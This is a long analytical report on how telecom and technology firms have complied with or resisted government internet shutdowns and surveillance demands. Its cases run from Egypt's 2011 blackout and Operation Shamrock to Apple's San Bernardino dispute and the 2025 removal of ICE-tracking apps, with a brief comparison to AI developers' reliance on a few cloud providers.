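In 2012, after a similar blackout in Syria, Cowie created an index based on the number of calls a government would have to make to shut down the internet, which he explained in Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?* He counted the companies in each country with a direct connection to a foreign provider and left out those that only sold access within the country.

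| Companies with connections abroad | Risk of disconnection | Number of countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Severe | 61 | Syria, Libya, Ethiopia |
| Fewer than 10 | Significant | 72 | Egypt, Iran, Pakistan |
| 10 to about 40 | Fairly low | 58 | China, India, Mexico |
| More than 40 | Very low | 32 | United States, Canada, Netherlands |

By this count, Egypt's government had fewer than ten companies to call, although it had licensed more than 200. With fewer than ten companies, sharing also seemed to become a serious extra risk, because several companies may depend on one cable or rent from one owner. Egypt's place in the table doesn't test the index, because Cowie devised the index with the Egyptian and Syrian blackouts in mind.

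China came out as fairly low risk in Cowie's index, yet *How many phone calls does it take to kill the internet?* (2018) points out that the government had blacked out the whole region of Xinjiang for ten months in 2009 and 2010. Cowie counted links between a country and the outside world, and a government can cut off a province without touching most of them. According to Global Voices, all of China's shutdowns had been regional except for an hour in April 2012, when nobody in mainland China could open overseas websites. India was in the same risk band as China, but Internet Society's *Internet Resilience Provides Clues for Verifying Internet Shutdown Risk* listed 12 shutdowns there in only part of 2024. The index may still be right about the risk of a nationwide shutdown in China or India, but it is a poor guide to the risk of regional ones.

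A count of companies also doesn't show whether they are free to refuse a shutdown order. In Scientific American, Cowie predicted that a US provider would send such a request to its lawyers and that injunctions and lawsuits would follow. He added that if Congress created a clear legal power to shut networks down, "anything is possible". Forty companies with a clause like Vodafone's in their licences might go offline faster than four without one. Many readers seem to have had similar doubts. Lemos's *Syria Outage Sheds Light on U.S. ‘Kill Switch’ Concerns* quotes Cowie as saying that people who wanted to change the model mostly thought their own country more vulnerable than he had rated it, and that nobody thought theirs less vulnerable.

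### Does state ownership predict shutdowns?

Telecom Egypt belonged to the state, so ownership could matter more than the number of companies. Freyburg and Garbe (2018), in *Blocking the Bottleneck*, tested this on 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. They recorded whether the state owned a majority of at least one internet provider, reasoning that even one such company may run cables the others need. They counted a shutdown whenever the authorities seriously disrupted access, including by blocking social media. Their counts work out as follows:

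| Government | State-controlled provider? | Elections | Shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| Autocracy | No | 5 | 3 |
| Democracy | Yes | 14 | 0 |
| Democracy | No | 8 | 1 |

Freyburg and Garbe conclude that autocracies find shutdowns easier when they own a provider. Their data support this only weakly, since chance alone would put all six of those shutdowns in the first row nearly one time in five. Freyburg and Garbe also had trouble deciding whether the disruptions in Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea, two of the six, were related to the elections, since both governments censor constantly. Without those two shutdowns, the figures for autocracies would be four out of six and three out of five. The type of government made far more difference than who owned the providers. Across all 33 elections, shutdowns were about as common without a state-controlled provider (4 of 13)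 as with one (6 of 20).

The four countries that had shutdowns without a state-controlled provider all had violent elections. The Republic of Congo had three providers, all private, and its interior minister told them to shut down on grounds of national security. Uganda had eight providers. In 2016 its government ordered them to block Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp on polling day, and all the major ones obeyed except Vodafone Uganda, whose main owners were British and Dutch. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that companies with owners in established democracies have more to lose at home by complying. That fits Uganda, though Vodafone had obeyed in Egypt five years earlier. Vodafone Uganda's refusal, if it was one, preserved access only for its own customers.

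### Iran's gateway

Internet shutdowns have become much more common since 2011. In September 2026, Vodafone, which now campaigns for stronger safeguards, cited a count of at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries during 2025, the most recorded in any year. Iran's government imposed two national shutdowns in 2026, from 8 to 25 January and from 1 March to 26 May.

Nearly all of Iran's foreign traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) reports that in January the number of machines outsiders could detect fell by 98.7 percent on the state telephone network, 95.5 percent on commercial providers and 94.4 percent on mobile networks. Yet Iranian networks kept announcing about as many routes as in normal times. The state company's gateway was discarding the traffic,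 so the providers didn't have to withdraw their routes.

In Iran's 2019 shutdown, by contrast, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) found that the method of disconnection differed from provider to provider. The paper also cites reports that the government controls all the major operators in one way or another, so Iran is a poor test of whether independent companies would have obeyed. By 2026 the companies' obedience hardly mattered, because Iran's officials used a central switch. Egypt's officials had used the threat of such a switch to win companies' cooperation.

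### The narrowest layer

A government that wants to stop something in a layered industry needs the cooperation of firms in only one layer, so it can pick whichever layer within its reach has the fewest firms. If each of Egypt's 214 providers independently had a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 88 percent. If all 214 depended on five upstream companies, each with the same independent 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal among the five would be only 5 percent. If the state owned the cables that all five used, it would not need their consent.

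AI developers that rent from the same few cloud companies are in a similar position to Egypt's smaller providers. Splitting one developer into ten wouldn't increase the number of cloud companies, and structural separation would make Google's model business a cloud customer too.

The comparison with Egypt is limited because Amazon, Microsoft and Google are private companies with large legal departments, and no licence obliges them to switch off a customer at a government's request. A cloud company that fought such a demand in court would protect every developer that rents from it, which Telecom Egypt would not have done for Vodafone. A privately owned chokepoint is therefore dangerous mainly when its owner has reasons to comply, and the owner's decision affects everyone who depends on it. More model companies would make a shutdown harder only if some of them could get their computing power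 elsewhere.

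## American phone and internet companies facing surveillance demands

Unlike Vodafone in Egypt, American phone and internet companies own their networks and can appeal to independent courts. The US government has sought their customers' messages and records since the Second World War, both with and without court orders. The companies it approached ranged from firms with only a handful of staff to some of the largest in the world.

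The effect of a company's refusal depends on the kind of surveillance. A request for one suspect's e-mail is a firm-specific demand. Bulk collection, copying everything that passes along a cable and searching it afterwards, is closer to a capability demand. The government can start with one willing company and add others later, and a company that refuses protects only the traffic that never crosses a cooperating company's cables.

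### Three telegraph companies

In August 1945 the US Army was losing its access to international telegrams as wartime censorship ended. ITT, RCA and Western Union carried most of these telegrams. The Army kept its access through a secret programme called Operation Shamrock, according to the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

Two Army representatives went to New York and asked ITT first, but an official there "very definitely and finally refused". Western Union agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the copying illegal. The two then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company wouldn't want to be the only one not cooperating. ITT's president agreed the same day, and RCA's president said he was willing too, though both wanted to hear from the attorney general first. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part.

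ITT refused for about three days, until the Army used Western Union's agreement to obtain ITT's, so the two companies did not decide independently. A larger industry might also have given in, because being the only company to refuse is no more comfortable among thirty than among three. But the secret would have been harder to keep. The executives worried that the telegraph workers' union would expose them. According to a 1946 Army letter, two or three people knew in each of two companies, and at that rate sixty to ninety people would have known across thirty companies.

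The companies also feared prosecution. The committee found no proof that the attorney general ever gave his approval, yet all three companies were handing over telegrams by early October. In 1947 they demanded fresh assurances. Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who said he was speaking for President Truman, promised ITT and RCA that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he couldn't bind his successors. The next year his office tried to get Congress to change the law, then let the bill drop to avoid a Senate floor debate. The companies received their last known assurance in 1949, and the programme ran for another 26 years.

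According to a Church Committee (1975) hearing, RCA and ITT gave the government most of their international telegrams, while Western Union's international company sorted its own and supplied only those of certain foreign targets and all those sent to one country. Western Union's company stopped in 1972, three years before the other two. The National Security Agency (NSA) had taken over the programme, and its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the programme's last two or three years.

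The telegraph companies apparently cooperated without pay, whereas Montesinos paid Peru's channel owners millions. Snider questioned the companies' executives for the Senate, and recounts in *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* that all of them denied receiving money or favours. A retired RCA executive said that the Army's request had been enough for him. Snider recommended leaving the companies' names out of the published report, because exposure might bring lawsuits and discourage other firms from helping. President Ford telephoned committee members to oppose publication and his attorney general argued against it in person, but the committee voted to publish.

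### AT&T, Qwest and the immunity law

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications without warrants. AT&T was helping within days of the programme's start that October, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?*, and one of its engineers later revealed a room that seemed to exist only to copy internet traffic for the agency. Most of the detail comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"* describes a decades-long partnership. PBS's *How AT&T Helped the NSA Spy on Millions* reports that AT&T put surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its internet hubs and shared billions of e-mails between 2003 and 2013. The NSA reminded its staff to be polite when visiting AT&T's buildings because this was "a partnership, not a contractual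 relationship", according to DW's *AT&T 'key partner in NSA spying'* (2015).

The documents don't name AT&T. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED pointed out that reporters identified it from other evidence, along with a second prominent helper, Verizon. AT&T responded that it volunteered information to investigators only when a life was in danger.

Internet networks pass traffic to one another, so AT&T's cables also carried the messages of people who had never been its customers. If someone chose a more private provider, their e-mail could still travel through an AT&T hub.

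Qwest, which provided local telephone service in 14 western states, refused to give the NSA its customers' calling records. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, had asked whether the agency had a warrant or other legal authority and learned that it didn't. Qwest had more than $20 billion of debt at the time, so it doesn't fit the view that financially weak firms give in first.

Nacchio later said that the government had punished Qwest by withholding secret contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He said the first request came in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks. But he made these claims while defending himself against insider trading charges, and the claim about the contracts helped explain why he had been optimistic about Qwest's revenue when he sold his shares. The judge kept most of the classified evidence out of the trial, and the jury convicted him in 2007.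 No court has tested the claim about the contracts. Whether or not it is true, other executives could read that Qwest had lost government business after refusing and that its head had gone to prison.

Companies that had cooperated fared better. Customers filed about forty lawsuits against them after newspapers exposed the programme, but in July 2008 Congress granted the companies retroactive immunity from private lawsuits, and a federal judge dismissed the cases the following year. Forrestal had been able to promise only that his own administration wouldn't prosecute. *Just How Much Did Tech Companies Play Footsie With the NSA?* (Tuccille, 2013), quoting Reuters, reports that the new law also offered immunity and payment to companies that obeyed future surveillance orders. Congress had removed the legal risk of complying, and Qwest gained nothing from having stayed within the law.

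### The argument that consolidation helps the state

In *The Master Switch* (2010), Tim Wu connected AT&T's help with surveillance to the mergers that reunited the telephone industry after the government broke it up in the 1980s. Shamrock fits his worry about governments that deal with only a few companies. AT&T's case fits less well, because the mergers that rebuilt the company came in 2005 and 2006, when the programme was already four years old.

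The writer Cory Doctorow argues that a concentrated technology industry and a surveillance state each have reasons to protect the other. No agency could order people to carry a tracking device or put their conversations in writing, but companies collect such records for profit, and police and spies can then ask for them. In return, officials argue against privacy laws that would hurt the companies. Doctorow cites Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras, which police promoted to householders and defended when town councils considered limits. He also recalls that in the 1950s the Pentagon told the Justice Department that the Korean War effort needed an intact AT&T, which helped the company delay its break-up by about thirty years.

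He thinks the number of firms matters because a few large ones can easily agree on what to ask of Congress. In the early 2000s the technology industry was about ten times the size of the entertainment industry, but its hundreds of quarrelling companies lost one copyright fight after another to about seven entertainment firms.

Doctorow's account explains why a giant might not want to refuse. It is less convincing as a case for a break-up, since smaller companies can also collect and sell personal data. US agencies buy location histories from brokers that are tiny compared with Google. The account also leaves out times when large companies took the government to court.

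### Google and Yahoo

In 2005 the Justice Department subpoenaed Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL for search records. It was defending a law meant to keep pornography away from children online, and it wanted the records for a study of how well the law would work. Only Google refused. In March 2006 a judge ordered Google to supply 50,000 web addresses from its index but none of its users' searches.

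Size doesn't explain why Google refused and the others complied, since Microsoft was larger than Google and had fought the same department over antitrust for years. Google's refusal also did little to stop the government, whose expert finished his study with searches from the other three companies. This was a capability demand, because any large sample of searches would do. The refusal did benefit Google's own users, whose searches stayed private.

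Yahoo had complied that time, but it resisted a much more serious demand the following year. A 2007 law let the government order companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. Yahoo refused and argued before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, that the orders violated the Constitution. It lost in April 2008. The government then asked the court to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day and to double the amount every week. Yahoo began to comply in May, before it owed any fines, and lost its appeal in August.

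The first day's fine would have been little more than 1 percent of Yahoo's average daily revenue. But the fine was set to double every week, so the total would have passed $7 billion within twelve weeks, about as much as Yahoo took in during all of 2007. Large revenue therefore helps a company hold out longer against a fixed fine, but adds little time when the fine keeps doubling.

Yahoo couldn't tell its customers about the case until the government released the documents in 2014, so it can't have fought for the publicity. Its defeat made it harder for other companies to refuse, because officials could tell them that the courts had approved such orders. A company that fights and loses may therefore leave the rest of its industry worse off than if it had complied.

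Companies could still decline to do more than the law required. Tuccille quotes a *New York Times* report that Google and Facebook discussed building secure online portals for delivering data the government had lawfully demanded. Twitter, a much smaller company, declined to make delivery easier. It still had to obey the orders, and the secret court rejected none of the 1,856 surveillance applications it received in 2012 (the government withdrew one).

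### Two small firms

Nicholas Merrill ran Calyx, a small internet provider in New York. In 2004 the FBI sent him a national security letter, a demand for customer records that needs no judge's approval, and forbade him to tell anyone about it. Merrill thought the letter was unconstitutional. He couldn't afford a long lawsuit, but the American Civil Liberties Union represented him without charge.

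A judge struck down the law behind the letter that year. Congress rewrote it, and in 2008 an appeals court ruled that the government must justify such a gag in court if the recipient objects. The FBI had dropped its demand for the records in 2006, and Merrill never handed them over. But he couldn't publicly identify himself as the plaintiff until 2010, and the last restrictions on what he could say ended only in 2015.

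The FBI made tens of thousands of requests a year through these letters, many to far larger companies, and hardly any recipients challenged them. Merrill's small company won a protection that all the others could use. The American Civil Liberties Union provided him with the legal resources that defenders of large firms think only a giant can have, but it can take on only a few such cases.

Ladar Levison, whose company Lavabit provided encrypted e-mail to about 400,000 people, had less help. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record whom one user, almost certainly Snowden, was writing to and when. Levison had obeyed narrow orders before, and he offered to write software to collect this one user's data for $3,500. The government instead obtained an order for Lavabit's private encryption keys, which would have exposed every customer's traffic. Levison first delivered them on paper, in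 type almost too small to read. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, which he did two days later. He then closed the company, so the keys no longer gave access to new messages.

Levison appeared at an important early hearing without a lawyer. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 without deciding whether the government may demand encryption keys, because he hadn't properly raised his main objections at the start. A company with a legal department would probably not have made that mistake. But a public company would have found it almost impossible to shut down its main product over one order, as Lavabit did, and explain the decision to its shareholders. Levison owned the business and needed nobody's consent. The shutdown protected his customers, but they lost their e-mail accounts.

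### Why companies of similar size behave differently

*Cooperation or Resistance?* argues against theories that treat technology companies as a bloc, either as the government's helpers or, in Rozenshtein's account, as a check on it. According to the chapter, a company's response to surveillance demands depends on four incentives: current events, the technical design of its products, its business model and what its customers want.

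Its example of how current events can affect a company's response is Google's 2006 refusal to comply with a subpoena. The dispute became public days before Google launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators thought the company was trying to improve its reputation for protecting users. They may have been partly right, but Google's lawyers had already objected to the subpoena in October 2005, so bad publicity about China more likely encouraged Google's resistance than started it.

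The way Microsoft stores data helps to explain why it went to court over e-mails held in Ireland. It keeps each customer's data in a nearby data centre and knows which country the data is in, so it could easily follow the rule it was asking for, that an American warrant doesn't reach data held abroad. That rule would have been harder for Google and Facebook to follow because they constantly move data between countries. Microsoft won on appeal in 2016, but two years later Congress changed the law so that warrants did reach data abroad.

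The third incentive comes from the business model. A company that sells devices can make its customers' data unreadable even to itself, but one that sells advertising needs to read that data. Lavabit is an extreme case, because it sold little except privacy and would have had little left to offer once the FBI had its encryption keys.

Companies give more weight to customers who pay. Google scanned the contents of Gmail messages to choose advertisements for 13 years despite complaints from individual users. In 2017, when it was trying to win business clients who disliked the practice, it announced that it would stop. No government demand was involved, so the chapter's suggestion that companies will also defend their corporate users more readily against the state rests on analogy.

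None of the four depends directly on a company's size, but size matters more once a company has decided to fight. In 2016 Microsoft sued over orders that barred it, often indefinitely, from telling customers that the government had taken their data. It had noticed the pattern because it received so many of these orders. Microsoft dropped the case after the Justice Department issued stricter guidelines in October 2017. Merrill had seen only one such gag, and it took him more than a decade to get it lifted.

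### Everyday requests

Court battles are rare compared with the demands companies process every day. In the first half of 2017, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?*, Facebook received 32,716 requests from American law enforcement and produced at least some data for 85 percent of them. Google received about half as many and produced data for 81 percent. Twitter received 2,111 and produced data for 77 percent. Twitter, the smallest of the three, complied least often, but the gap is narrow and the companies may have received different kinds of requests.

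*Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries* (Fang 2024) draws on interviews with 20 people who had answered search warrants for technology companies and 27 investigators and prosecutors. Some of the company staff talked about protecting privacy and some about helping the police, but they talked more about their workload and about warrants they couldn't interpret. Warrants are hard to interpret because police officers don't know how a company organises its data, and the company's staff usually don't see the evidence behind the warrant. An officer who asks for a "buddy list" may get nothing because the company calls it a friends list. A lawyer at a rental company received warrants for "session times", which means how long someone stays logged in, and thought they were asking how long customers had rented something.

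Staff cope by guessing what the officer needs. When a warrant asks for "all records", they may send data from only the one or two products for which the company is best known. Larger companies receive enough warrants to justify building software that extracts a standard package of data. One director said that staff might then use the same tool unchanged for up to two years, sending its standard output even when a warrant asked for something else. The police may therefore get less data than a judge authorised, or sometimes more, even though nobody at the company decided to resist or to help.

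A company's size also discourages the police from disputing what it hands over. One deputy chief said a local prosecutor with a backlog of violent crimes could spend a month fighting "a giant company that has a jet full of really sophisticated lawyers" or accept what the company had sent. Prosecutors often accept it. A large company can therefore withhold data without going to court, although its lawyers are much less likely to deter the NSA or the Justice Department than a county prosecutor.

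Fang's study can't show whether small companies behave differently. Of its 20 company staff, 12 worked for firms with more than 5,000 employees, six worked for firms with 500 to 5,000, and two were outside lawyers. None worked for a phone company or an internet provider, so the study doesn't cover firms like AT&T or Calyx.

### What the AT&T break-up changed

The American telephone industry also offers a rough test of structural separation. In 1984 the government split AT&T's local telephone business into seven regional companies and left AT&T with the long-distance network. The NSA's main programme with AT&T dates from 1985. Much less is known about what the old monopoly did for the agency, so a true before-and-after comparison isn't possible.

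The breakup of AT&T created seven regional phone companies. Qwest, which bought one of them, US West, in 2000, later refused to give the NSA its customers' records, as advocates of fragmentation would predict. But Qwest could protect only its own customers' records, and Verizon, which grew out of other regional companies, helped the NSA.

The long-distance network mattered most for bulk surveillance, and the break-up left it whole. By 2001 AT&T had serious long-distance competitors, including MCI, Sprint and Qwest, so no one company carried all the traffic. The NSA could still collect an enormous amount from a single willing partner. Splitting the network among more owners would have reduced what each could hand over, but it would also have given the NSA more companies to ask, and the agency needed only some of them to agree.

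## Apple's refusal in 2016 and its concessions in 2025

The NSA could collect messages through whichever phone company was willing to help, but in 2016 the FBI wanted software to get into a dead gunman's iPhone, and it said only Apple could supply it. Apple refused, in court and in public, and the case is still the obvious example for the view that a giant can say no to its own government. Apple made concessions in 2025 even though it was far bigger by then, with annual revenue of about $416 billion, up from $234 billion ten years earlier, which suggests that size was not what mattered most. That year it removed an app from its store on the day the Justice Department asked, without a court order, and it withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers after a secret notice from their government.

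### The San Bernardino order

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people at a county health department event in San Bernardino, California. Police shot them dead a few hours later. The FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C owned by the county, which agreed to a search. But the phone was locked with a four-digit passcode. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and its software imposed longer and longer waits between guesses.

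Apple gave the FBI the phone's backups from iCloud, its online storage service. The latest was made six weeks before the attack. The phone might have made a new backup on a familiar wi-fi network, but it no longer could because county staff had reset the account's password at the FBI's request.

On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to write a special version of the iPhone's operating system, before hearing from the company. The software would switch off the erase function, remove the waits between guesses, and let the FBI send passcode guesses from a computer instead of typing them by hand. Each guess would then take about 80 milliseconds, a limit set by the hardware, so the FBI could try all 10,000 codes in under 14 minutes. The FBI couldn't write the software itself because an iPhone runs only system software digitally signed by Apple. The order allowed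 Apple to lock the software to this one phone and keep it on its own premises.

Pym acted under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make New York Telephone, then part of AT&T, help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much of a burden helping would place on it and whether the FBI could manage without its help.

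Apple argued that this went much further than the 1977 case, in which the telephone company only had to lend equipment and lines it already used. Congress had considered requiring companies like Apple to keep their products open to the police but had never done so. Apple also argued that computer code is speech, so an order to write it violated the First Amendment. One of its managers estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

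Prosecutors replied that a company with more than 100,000 employees and over $200 billion in annual revenue could bear the burden of complying. Apple's wealth paid for excellent lawyers, but it also made it harder to argue that the burden was too great. In a footnote, the prosecutors added that they could demand Apple's source code and signing key instead, and they cited the ruling against Lavabit, a small encrypted e-mail company.

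Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter to customers within hours of the order. He called the software a back door and warned that the government could demand it again for any other iPhone. His fear was reasonable, since Manhattan's district attorney said his office alone had 175 iPhones it couldn't open. Apple had support in court from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon, Lavabit and even AT&T, which thought Congress should settle the matter.

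### Seventy earlier orders

Apple hadn't always objected. According to prosecutors in a parallel case in New York, it had obeyed at least 70 orders since 2008 to take data off locked iPhones, and its guidelines for the police suggested how to word them. Those phones ran older software that Apple could get past with tools it already had. In September 2014 Apple made the key to a phone's data depend on the owner's passcode, which it didn't know, so it would have to build new tools to help the police.

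Apple's change of design doesn't fully explain its change of policy. The New York phone belonged to Jun Feng, a drug dealer, and still ran the older software, so Apple could have opened it without much trouble. The company objected only after the magistrate judge, James Orenstein, declined to sign the order in October 2015 and asked for its views. Apple told him that forced extraction without clear legal authority could damage its brand. On 29 February 2016, while the California case was under way, Orenstein ruled for Apple, holding that the government couldn't use the All Writs Act to obtain a power that Congress had considered and withheld. The ruling didn't bind Pym or any other judge, and the government dropped its appeal in April after someone supplied Feng's passcode.

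Apple's resistance in New York therefore began with a sceptical judge. Vodafone's engineers in Egypt had no comparable judge to turn to, and a company with ten times Vodafone's money would not have had one either.

### Whether the public was on Apple's side

Polls from early 2016 only partly support the claim, often made by defenders of large firms, that public standing is one of a giant's resources. A Pew Research Center poll taken a few days after the order found that 51 percent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent thought it should not. Even iPhone owners leaned towards unlocking it, by 47 percent to 43. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the same week found that 46 percent agreed with Apple's decision to oppose the order and 35 percent disagreed. In March, a poll by CBS News and the *New York Times* found 50 percent in favour of unlocking the phone and 45 percent against.

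Question wording probably explains some of the difference between the polls. Pew's question mentioned the FBI's investigation into the attack, and that reminder may have made respondents less worried about software security. None of the polls suggests that Apple had broad public support. Donald Trump, then running for president, called for a boycott of Apple.

A large minority of Americans, 38 percent, agreed with Apple, even though the government could hardly have chosen a better case. That support may have been enough to prevent legislation. Two senators circulated a bill in April 2016 to make companies obey orders of this kind, but it made no progress. A small firm with the same arguments would probably have struggled to get that many Americans to form any opinion of it.

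### The contractor that opened the phone

Pym had set a hearing for 22 March. The day before, the government asked her to postpone it because an outside party had shown the FBI another way into the phone. A week later the government told her it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. It asked her to cancel the order, and the case ended without a ruling on Apple's challenge.

In 2017 Senator Dianne Feinstein said the FBI had paid $900,000 for the method. The *Washington Post* identified the seller in 2021 as Azimuth Security, a small Australian company that finds software flaws and sells its discoveries to governments. Its researchers got in through a flaw in Mozilla code that Apple used to connect accessories to the iPhone's charging port. They combined it with other flaws to take control of the phone's processor, then switched off the limit on passcode guesses.

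The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FBI hadn't looked very hard for a way into the phone before going to court. The unit with the best contacts among hacking contractors joined the search only days before the order. Its chief asked around and found a contractor who was already about 90 percent of the way to a solution. The report also describes an FBI official who was unhappy that the contractor succeeded because it ended the case against Apple, and some of those involved apparently wanted a legal precedent at least as much as access to the phone.

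In this report's terms, the FBI presented its demand as firm-specific, but it turned out to be a capability demand. Only Apple could sign new software, but the FBI could get what it wanted from anyone skilled enough to break the existing software. Apple's refusal therefore had about as little effect as Google's in 2006, when other companies supplied the search records. Having many small firms helped the state here, because one of them had what it wanted and was willing to sell it.

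The refusal still had some value. The FBI's method worked on only a narrow range of older iPhones, and it stopped working when Mozilla fixed the flaw a month or two later. A ruling against Apple would have covered every model and every future case. But competition among hacking firms soon lowered the price of unlocking iPhones without Apple's help. By 2018 a start-up called Grayshift was selling police departments a box that could open 300 iPhones for $15,000, or $50 per phone. Apple responded that summer with an update that blocked data transfer through an iPhone's port once the phone had been locked for an hour.

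The 2016 dispute set no precedent for either side, and it resumed in January 2020, when the attorney general publicly pressed Apple to unlock two iPhones that belonged to a gunman who had attacked a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. Apple again handed over cloud data but declined to build a way into the phones, and the FBI again opened them without Apple's help.

### Why large companies might resist

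The San Bernardino case is one of the main examples in *Surveillance Intermediaries*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. His starting point is that police and intelligence agencies now depend on a few companies that hold most people's messages and files. He thinks these companies have financial and ideological reasons to resist the agencies' demands. Customers, especially abroad, may leave a company that seems too close to Washington, and many people who run and staff the companies dislike surveillance.

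Apple used all three methods of resistance that Rozenshtein describes. It went to court, which turned a quiet favour into a formal dispute, with a judge and a delay. Its 2014 redesign was an example of what he calls technological unilateralism, because the company changed what the police could get without asking anyone. Cook's letter was meant to rally the public.

Resistance also draws in other parts of the state. Courts and Congress learn about practices they would otherwise miss. Within the executive, departments responsible for trade or foreign relations may side with the company against the police. A firm that can't win alone may therefore win by dividing the government, and a giant with exports and thousands of employees is better placed to find allies there. Rozenshtein also sees a drawback, which is that companies that design their products to prevent lawful surveillance can overrule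 a choice made by voters' representatives.

*Digital Switzerlands* (Eichensehr 2019) extends the theory to companies that face many governments at once. The title comes from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said in 2017 that technology companies should become a "Digital Switzerland". The phrase implies that the companies are equal to governments and neutral between them, and Eichensehr tests both claims. Some of the companies have more money than Switzerland, and their user numbers can rival China's population. But they have no territory, and any country where they operate can compel them.

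Eichensehr is less optimistic than Rozenshtein about how reliably companies resist governments. Critics once attacked Yahoo and Google for helping foreign governments violate human rights. The companies then began to oppose foreign governments, and after Snowden's leaks they sometimes opposed their own. Eichensehr warned that they could easily switch back. She describes companies, users and governments as a triangle in which any two may side against the third. A company that wants to look neutral may also do nothing while a government targets its users.

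### The day Apple removed ICEBlock

ICEBlock was a free iPhone app that let people mark where they had seen officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Joshua Aaron, a software developer in Texas, released it in Apple's App Store in the spring of 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helps represent him, and its *Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his side of what followed. The app had about 20,000 users in late June, when CNN ran a story about it. Senior officials immediately suggested that Aaron might be committing a crime, and Attorney General Pam Bondi told him to "watch out". Apple kept the app in its store for three more months, as its users passed one million.

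On 2 October Bondi told Fox News, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple removed it the same day and told Aaron only that it had heard from law enforcement. There was no warrant, subpoena or court order. The complaint says this appears to be the first time in nearly fifty years that Apple has removed an American app because the American government demanded it. It also alleges that other officials threatened Apple or offered it inducements, though Aaron's lawyers don't yet know who they were or what they said.

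Apple told reporters it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. Eight days earlier a gunman had fired on an ICE office in Dallas, killing two detainees, and the FBI said he had searched for apps that tracked ICE officers. Apple may have been worried about another attack. The demand may also have mattered less than Bondi claimed, since an attorney general has reasons to take credit. But the shooting alone didn't prompt Apple to act, since it waited until the day the Justice Department called.

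Google removed a similar app, Red Dot, from its store at about the same time. It said the Justice Department hadn't approached it and that the app broke Google's rules. If that is right, one demand produced two removals. The stores' decisions weren't independent, much as ITT's wasn't in 1945, when it gave in to the Army after learning that Western Union had.

The pressure soon reached services that were harder to describe as dangerous:

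| App or group | What people shared | Who removed it | Where it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEBlock | Current sightings on a map | Apple | No Android version existed |
| Red Dot | Current sightings | Apple and Google | In neither store |
| Eyes Up | Videos of ICE operations, checked before publication | Apple | Google's store and its own website |
| ICE Sightings – Chicagoland | Sightings in and around Chicago | Facebook | A second Facebook group with new rules |

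Mark Hodges, who made Eyes Up, says the app gives no live locations. Apple told him the app broke a guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content" and rejected his appeal, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). It is hard to connect that explanation with officers' safety. The Chicago group had about 70,000 users when Facebook disabled it in mid-October, the Miami Herald reported.

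### The developers went to court

Apple, Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, didn't sue over any of this. Kassandra Rosado, who ran the Chicago group, and Hodges, both individuals with small operations, sued Bondi and the secretary of homeland security in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos* (2026) noted that the technology companies weren't parties to the case. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, represented the pair, as the American Civil Liberties Union had represented Nicholas Merrill when the FBI demanded his customers' records.

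These suits relied on a rule about jawboning. Calvert (2026), in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*, places them after two Supreme Court decisions from 2024. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Court held that an official may not threaten companies in order to punish or suppress someone else's speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, it ruled that people who blamed the government for social media companies' decisions could not sue, because they hadn't shown that the government caused those decisions. A silenced speaker can therefore sue even if the company doesn't object, but has to prove what happened between the company and the government.

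Bondi had made that easier by boasting. Judge Jorge Alonso granted Rosado and Hodges a preliminary injunction in April 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*, he reasoned that officials had demanded the removals and hinted that Facebook and Apple could face prosecution if they refused. Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers* reports that he called the officials' social media posts "thinly veiled threats". Alonso refused to dismiss the case in August. On 12 November the government agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to FIRE's *VICTORY*.

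The order restrains officials and requires them to tell Apple and Meta about the ruling, but it doesn't require Apple to restore Eyes Up. Despite winning against the government, the developers still lacked access to the iPhone four days after the settlement, when The Indianapolis Focal was still directing readers to Google's store and the app's website.

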